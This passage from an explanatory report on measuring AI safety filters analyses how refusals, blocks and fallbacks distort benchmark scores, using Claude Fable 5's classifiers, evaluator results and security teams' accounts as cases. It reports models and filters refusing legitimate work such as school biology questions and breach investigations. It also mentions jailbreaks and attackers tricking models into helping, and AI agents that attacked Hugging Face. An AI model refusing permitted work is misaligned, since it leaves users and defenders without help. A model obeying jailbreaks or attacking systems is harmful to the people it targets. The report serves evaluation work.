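Small groups are just as sensitive to refusals. In the active sessions, where accounts also searched for harmful keywords, the audit has roughly 100 videos for each combination of country, age and stage. Five refusals in one of these groups could move its harm rate by about five percentage points. The differences between age groups within France and Sweden were only 7 to 9 points.

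Refusals were not the largest source of missing data. The researchers sampled 6,068 videos and obtained usable labels from still frames for 5,227. The missing 14% includes unavailable videos and unreadable outputs as well as refusals. Some of the unavailable videos may have been removed for breaking TikTok's rules, and their absence would also make the platform look safer than it was.

*DistressBench* reports blank responses by type of conversation, which can reveal concentrations that an average would hide. Fable 5 gave blank responses 7.5% of the time overall, but 34.2% of the time in conversations with a pattern of escalation and 20.7% of the time in those about distress triggered by trauma. The rate was 0.8% for both suicidal ideation and suicide planning.

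The researchers conclude that the filter responds to agitation and not to lethal danger. But when they grouped conversations by how far the user had gone towards harm, 17.8% had blank responses at the planning stage, compared with 2.4% at the contemplation stage. The filter seems not to have responded to suicide plans in particular, but it may have responded to some other kind of planned harm.

Missing runs can also be concentrated in one model. Zhao and Lin excluded 174 runs of permitted tasks (2.6% of such runs across the 12 models) because the agent had asked someone to verify a detail and the test had no scripted reply. Counting them as failures would lower paired success by 0.2 points for one model but by 7.7 points for another. Many neighbouring models in the results are less than 7.7 points apart, so a tester should check each model's missing share before deciding it is too small to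 matter.

### Matching the rule to the question

In an invented test, a tester sends 100 benign and 100 harmful requests. The filter blocks 12 of the benign requests, and the model answers 80 well and 8 badly. The filter blocks 60 of the harmful requests, and the model refuses 25 of the rest and gives harmful answers to 15. The tester can get four different results from this log, each correct for a different question.

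| Question | How to count a block | Result |
|---|---|---|
| User experience: how often do legitimate users get good help? | As a failure | 80% |
| Model capability: how well can the model do the tasks? | As missing | 80% to 92%, with 91% on answered requests |
| System safety: how often does an attacker get harmful content? | As no harm delivered | 15% |
| Filter accuracy: does the filter stop the right requests? | As a catch if the request is harmful, a false positive if it is benign | 60% detection, 12% false positives |

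The rule in *DistressBench* is the right one for measuring user experience. A legitimate user who receives nothing has not been helped, whether because of a filter, a token limit or an overloaded server. The tester can calculate the score without knowing the cause, although a developer needs to know it to fix the problem. If a fallback model answers instead, its answer should count, because that is what the user receives.

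The rule in *BioDisclose* works for measuring system safety if the response really was a block, not a timeout, and no harmful content had already reached the user. Yan and colleagues would remove blocks that arrived as blank responses. In the invented test, this would give 15 harmful answers out of 40, or 37.5%, which instead measures how the model handles requests that get past the filter. That rate is useful to someone who wants to improve the model's training, but it overstates the harm that the whole system delivers per request.

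Filter accuracy is the only one of the four that requires knowing both what caused the blank and whether the request was harmful. A tester can get the cause from a saved stop reason and the harmfulness from the pairs that Zhao and Lin built. Without the stop reason, a tester can count server errors as correctly blocked requests. Erdem withdrew a refusal rate of 42% because of the same kind of mistake. *Harm or Humor* combines the filter's decisions with the model's own classifications under its "harmful" label, so the label measures filter accuracy only if the tester reports the blanks separately.

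Capability is the hardest thing to measure from a log that includes blocked tasks. Leaving out the blocked tasks is acceptable when there are very few, as with the 6 refusals in *PentestEval*. When there are more, a report should give the number of missing tasks alongside the score on answered tasks, and compare two models only on tasks that both answered. Finding out what a model would have done on the blocked tasks requires running it without the filter.

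## Evidence from filters in public use

A filter in a public product is harder to measure than one in a laboratory, because the developer can retune it at any time and outsiders see only part of what it does. Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case. Anthropic has published several figures for its filters, outside evaluators have benchmarked the model, and security teams have described how the filters blocked their work. Almost all of this evidence concerns blocked requests, so it reveals more about false positives than about misses.

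### Three versions in two months

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, after learning of the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found, the US government applied export controls that required the company to keep foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1. Bove (2026) independently confirmed the return in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

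| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic changed | Model that answers flagged requests |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch, with almost all biology blocked | Opus 4.8 |
| July 1 | New cyber classifier, which flags more benign coding requests | Opus 4.8 |
| August 7 | Narrower biology filter | Opus 5 |

The model's name stayed the same throughout, so two block rates published for "Claude Fable 5" may come from different filters. Anthropic had also replaced the substitute model (last column) by August 7. A stronger substitute raises any score that includes fallback answers, even if neither Fable 5 nor its filter has changed.

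### What the developer's figures leave out

Anthropic reports that the July classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but doesn't say how many attempts it tested or how varied they were. Even with no failures, supporting that claim would take about 300 independent attempts, and 300 rewordings of one prompt count as far fewer. Anthropic also trained the classifier specifically to block this behaviour. The figure is therefore a detection rate for one known technique, and weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a version adapted to evade it.

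Anthropic says that in the very small fraction of cases that still get through, the model may provide information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, these are raw misses but not true misses. The company also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is an outside opinion, but the developer relayed it and gave no rate. Anthropic also doesn't say how much the new classifier increased false positives in coding work, so they could have risen from 1% to 1.1% or from 1% to 10%.

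Anthropic's August figure, from its own testing, is that the new biology filter reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. This figure doesn't separate false positives from correct catches, since a fallback can be either. Suppose the old filter produced 1,000 fallbacks, 50 of them on harmful requests, and the new one produces 150 on the same traffic. Those 150 could include all 50 harmful requests or none of them, and the reduction would be 85% in both cases.

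| What the new filter does | Harmful requests caught | Benign requests blocked | Fall in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still catches every harmful request | 50 | 100 | 89% |
| Misses every harmful request | 0 | 150 | 84% |

Total fallbacks drop by 85% in both rows. Anthropic says it verified that the retrained classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. This makes the case in the bottom row very unlikely, but Anthropic gives no detection rate for either version of the classifier.

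The number of biology requests is also missing, so nobody outside Anthropic can convert the 85% reduction into a block rate. For example, if the launch filter diverted 95% of biology requests, the new one would divert about 14% of the same requests. Most of the remaining fallbacks may be intentional, because Anthropic still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. It says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. The improvement mainly helps people who ask about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork.

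A third figure uses a different unit, sessions. The website Tech Jacks Solutions cites early data from Anthropic in which the classifier triggered a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If each session contained 20 requests and blocks were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. But blocks fall unevenly across users. The website also says developers reported that the classifier may flag ordinary backend work, such as configuring system prompts.

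None of these figures comes with a count, unlike the 0.38-point rise in refusals that Anthropic reported for its older classifiers.

### Two scores for the same model

Outside evaluators handled Fable 5's blocked answers in different ways. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects their results, which predate the suspension and so apply to the launch filter. Fallback to Opus 4.8 was optional through the API but automatic in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event that evaluators had to search for.

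Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks, published its results both ways.

| Test | With Opus 4.8's answers | Refusals as failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% | 0.22 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% | 37.62 points |

On GPQA Diamond, the change of rule moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The overall index hardly moved. A simple formula accounts for both results:

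difference = share of questions diverted × substitute's accuracy on those questions

If both scores come from the same runs, they also limit what share of GPQA Diamond questions the filter could have diverted. Opus 4.8 answered 37.62% of all the questions correctly in Fable 5's place, so the filter diverted at least that share. Fable 5 answered 55.56% correctly, so the filter diverted at most the remaining 44.44%. Fable 5 was therefore right on between 89% and 100% of the questions that reached it. The 55.56% score is a fair description of what a chemistry tutor would have received from the API without fallback, but it's a very poor measure of the model's ability to answer science questions.

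The overall index may have changed little because the filter diverted very few of its tasks, or because it diverted more but Opus 4.8 failed most of them, so counting them as failures barely lowered the index. The first explanation is more likely, since Vals AI reported refusals of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions and reported that the performance loss was in those domains. But a difference of 0.22 points doesn't prove that the filter intervened on only 0.22% of the tasks.

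Artificial Analysis, which compares models on a composite of ten tests, published a single score for Fable 5 that included fallback answers from Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks. Fable 5 came first at 64.9, 3.5% above Opus 4.8. That lead is between two and four points, depending on whether "3.5%" is a relative difference or a difference in points. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on the diverted tasks as on the rest, counting them as failures would lower Fable 5's score by roughly five points and put it behind Opus 4.8.

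On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, Fable 5 scored a record 53% after refusing 9% of the questions. If refusals counted as failures, its score would be between 44% and 53%. A blended score, which measures two models together, is still reasonable to publish because users of Anthropic's apps get blended answers. But readers can't separate the two models' performance without the results for each task.

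The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable outcomes, did separate them.

| Tasks | Fable 5 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched by the filter | 22.8% | 23.8% |
| Diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% | Not given |
| All tasks | 22.0% | 24.0% |

Fable 5's lower pass rate on diverted tasks could mean that Opus 4.8, the substitute model, was weaker or that the filter diverted harder tasks. GPT-5.5's results support the first explanation. It passed 23.8% of the tasks that were not diverted and 24.0% of all tasks, so it must have passed about 24% to 25% of the diverted ones, which means they were no harder for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 also took over partway through some tasks, and having to continue another model's work might have hurt its performance.

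The evaluators reportedly found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, which doesn't fit the combined pass rate of 22.0%. If 35% of the tasks were diverted to another model, the combined rate would be 21.0%. A rate of 22.0% would mean that only about 15% were diverted, and rounding can't explain a gap this large. The 35% may include tasks on which the filter fired without changing which model did the work, or one of the figures may be wrong. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the pass rates are safer to cite than the refusal rate.

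The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests, published no verified score for Fable 5 because it didn't want to expose its private questions. Anthropic required users to let the company keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. A missing score in a comparison table can therefore reflect a data policy, and counting it as a filter block would be a mistake.

### A probe with 120 exam questions

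*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which has no named author or date, reports a test using 120 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. The tester sent each question to Fable 5 through Claude Code, and the filter blocked 43 of them (36%).

| Subject | Blocked out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
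| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions include one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long the body takes to rebuild its phosphocreatine after hard exercise. The tester ran the same questions through Opus 4.8 with the same software, and it answered all 120. No run timed out, and every block came with an error message about Anthropic's usage policy. These controls make it hard to dispute that the questions were blocked, which is not true of many tests with blank responses.

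The average of 36% is much less informative because it depends on which subjects the tester chose. Biology, chemistry and medicine alone would have given 71%, and mathematics, philosophy and econometrics alone would have given 0%. The Wilson interval of 28% to 45% assumes a random sample, but the tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight hand-picked subjects, so 36% is not a natural estimate for any population of requests.

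The figures for single subjects are more useful, but each rests on only 15 questions. The filter blocked none of the computer security questions, but its true block rate for that subject could still be about 18%. The tester's main finding that the filter blocks school biology more often than virology is also uncertain. If the filter treated the two subjects alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. A much safer conclusion is that the filter blocked most questions in both subjects.

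The computer security result and Vals AI's refusal rate of nearly 100% on cybersecurity questions can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Multiple-choice questions test knowledge of concepts and don't ask for code or an attack on a system, so they may not have triggered the cyber filter. Neither result would be a good estimate for the other kind of question.

The questions are harmless, but Anthropic probably intended many of the 43 blocks, since it chose to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked.

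The probe's most serious weakness is its missing date. The pattern fits the filter in use before August 7, and the August update was aimed at this kind of educational question, so repeating the probe today would presumably produce fewer blocks in biology. The tester also warns that Anthropic may retune the classifier without changing the model. Blocked requests in the probe returned a hard error in Claude Code, whereas *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes an automatic handoff to Opus 4.8 in the same product. The difference might be due to the probe's use of a script to run Claude Code, or to a different software version.

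### Defenders blocked in the middle of an incident

Security teams have given several accounts of how blocks affect their work, which exam questions don't show. After OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, Hugging Face wanted to use its own AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 logged events. PromptArmor's *How OpenAI hacked Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's technical write-up, which says that Claude Opus and Fable "refused a large part of that work" because their safeguards treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one. The company then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

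OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent, had a similar experience in October. Someone gained access to an old system on October 16, and the breach may have exposed customers' API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. The Korean broadcaster SBS's article *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"* summarises an October 20 Axios report on how AI models behaved during the response. Dax Raad, a co-creator of OpenCode, said the attackers kept going for 48 hours and his team had to run its own AI agents around the clock. The models helped at first but began to refuse, apparently once the investigation reached code that might be malicious. OpenCode later gained access to Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme that gives verified defenders models with looser restrictions.

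In the OpenCode case, the team was defending its own system throughout, but the material given to the model changed. Filters that read files and tool results, as Fable 5's does, will process the attacker's code in any serious investigation. A benign test set of short security questions would not cover this situation. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises teams to try their AI tools on real malicious files before they need the tools.

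These accounts show that filters sometimes block legitimate defenders at bad moments. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many other teams investigated a breach with the same models and had no trouble. Teams that were blocked are also much more likely to write about their experience than teams that weren't. *The Batch*'s letter *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused security requests on a team's own software, and it has the same limitation. Such accounts also don't usually distinguish a filter's block from a model's refusal.

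For *Choose your fighter*, published in August 2026, security researchers at Cisco Talos gave AI models about 80,000 simulated log records and asked whether the records were real or synthetic. The task is harmless but uses the same tools as an investigation. The models worked in panels of four reviewers, each a copy of the same model with different instructions, such as "threat hunter".

In early tests, safeguards blocked 21 of Fable 5's 31 attempts, even though the researchers used an account from Anthropic's programme for verified security professionals, which relaxes the safeguards. The block rate depends on the unit:

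- 68% of attempts
- 50% of the 20 planned reviews, after retries
- every panel, since at no reasoning setting did all four reviewers finish

The 50% figure is relevant to someone who can use any single review, but Cisco Talos needed complete panels and got none. The 31 attempts all used one dataset and included retries of the same reviews, so they are much weaker evidence about defensive work in general than 31 different tasks would be.

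Cisco Talos left Fable 5 out of the main comparison of 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting. For the models it included, Talos divided the total cost and time of all attempts, including failed ones, by the number of complete panels. This is a sensible way to score blocked answers when the user will keep trying. Fable 5 took 3.1 attempts per usable review, so a model with the same price per attempt and no blocks would have cost about a third as much per usable review.

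Blocks and refusals were also more common when models reasoned for longer. Claude Sonnet 5 had none at the low and medium reasoning settings, one at high, four at the next setting and five at the maximum. All eight of Fable 5's attempts at the maximum setting ended in a block. The most likely explanation is that a longer run gives the filter more text and tool results to react to, but the counts are small and Cisco Talos didn't test the cause. A tester who measures a filter at a low reasoning setting may therefore underestimate how often it interrupts people who use a higher one.

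Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues from such cases that defenders should control their own safeguards and keep a model available that won't refuse. It also advises every security team to measure its own refusal rate, which is good advice because a team should base its decision on how often its own requests are refused. The argument for removing the provider's filter is less convincing. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* notes that attackers in recent breaches tricked models into treating their work as legitimate defence, so a filter that accepts every plausible defender would accept those attackers too. Verified access is a better answer in principle, but Cisco Talos had it and safeguards still blocked two thirds of its attempts.

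### Misuse that nobody flagged

When a filter misses a harmful request, there is no block or fallback to count, and the attacker has no reason to complain to the provider. Loosening a filter too far therefore produces the same public signs as improving it: fewer fallbacks, fewer complaints and higher benchmark scores.

Reported jailbreaks fill some of this gap. Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to submit bypasses of Fable 5, and said in June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The number of submissions depends on how many people are looking and what they earn by reporting, so a month with few submissions isn't evidence of a strong filter. The number also doesn't measure harm. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would rate each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how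 easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. The Amazon bypass would presumably score low on added capability, because much weaker models could do the same work.

A provider could also look for misses directly by having people read a sample of the requests that its filter passed, but this would take a lot of reading because misses are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the filter catches 90% of those, about one in 100,000 of the requests it passes is a miss. Reviewers would have to read roughly 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding one, and they might not recognise it, since a good jailbreak looks harmless. Searching for suspicious patterns across an account takes less work, but it finds only the kinds of misuse that someone has thought to search for.

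Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports on a Cisco Talos study of prompt histories and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. The hackers had used tools including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini to write malware and hunt for software flaws, and they easily got past the models' safeguards. The logs come from people careless enough to expose them, so they can't be used to estimate a miss rate either. But they show that harmful work was getting through in ordinary use, which counts of blocks or complaints would not have revealed.
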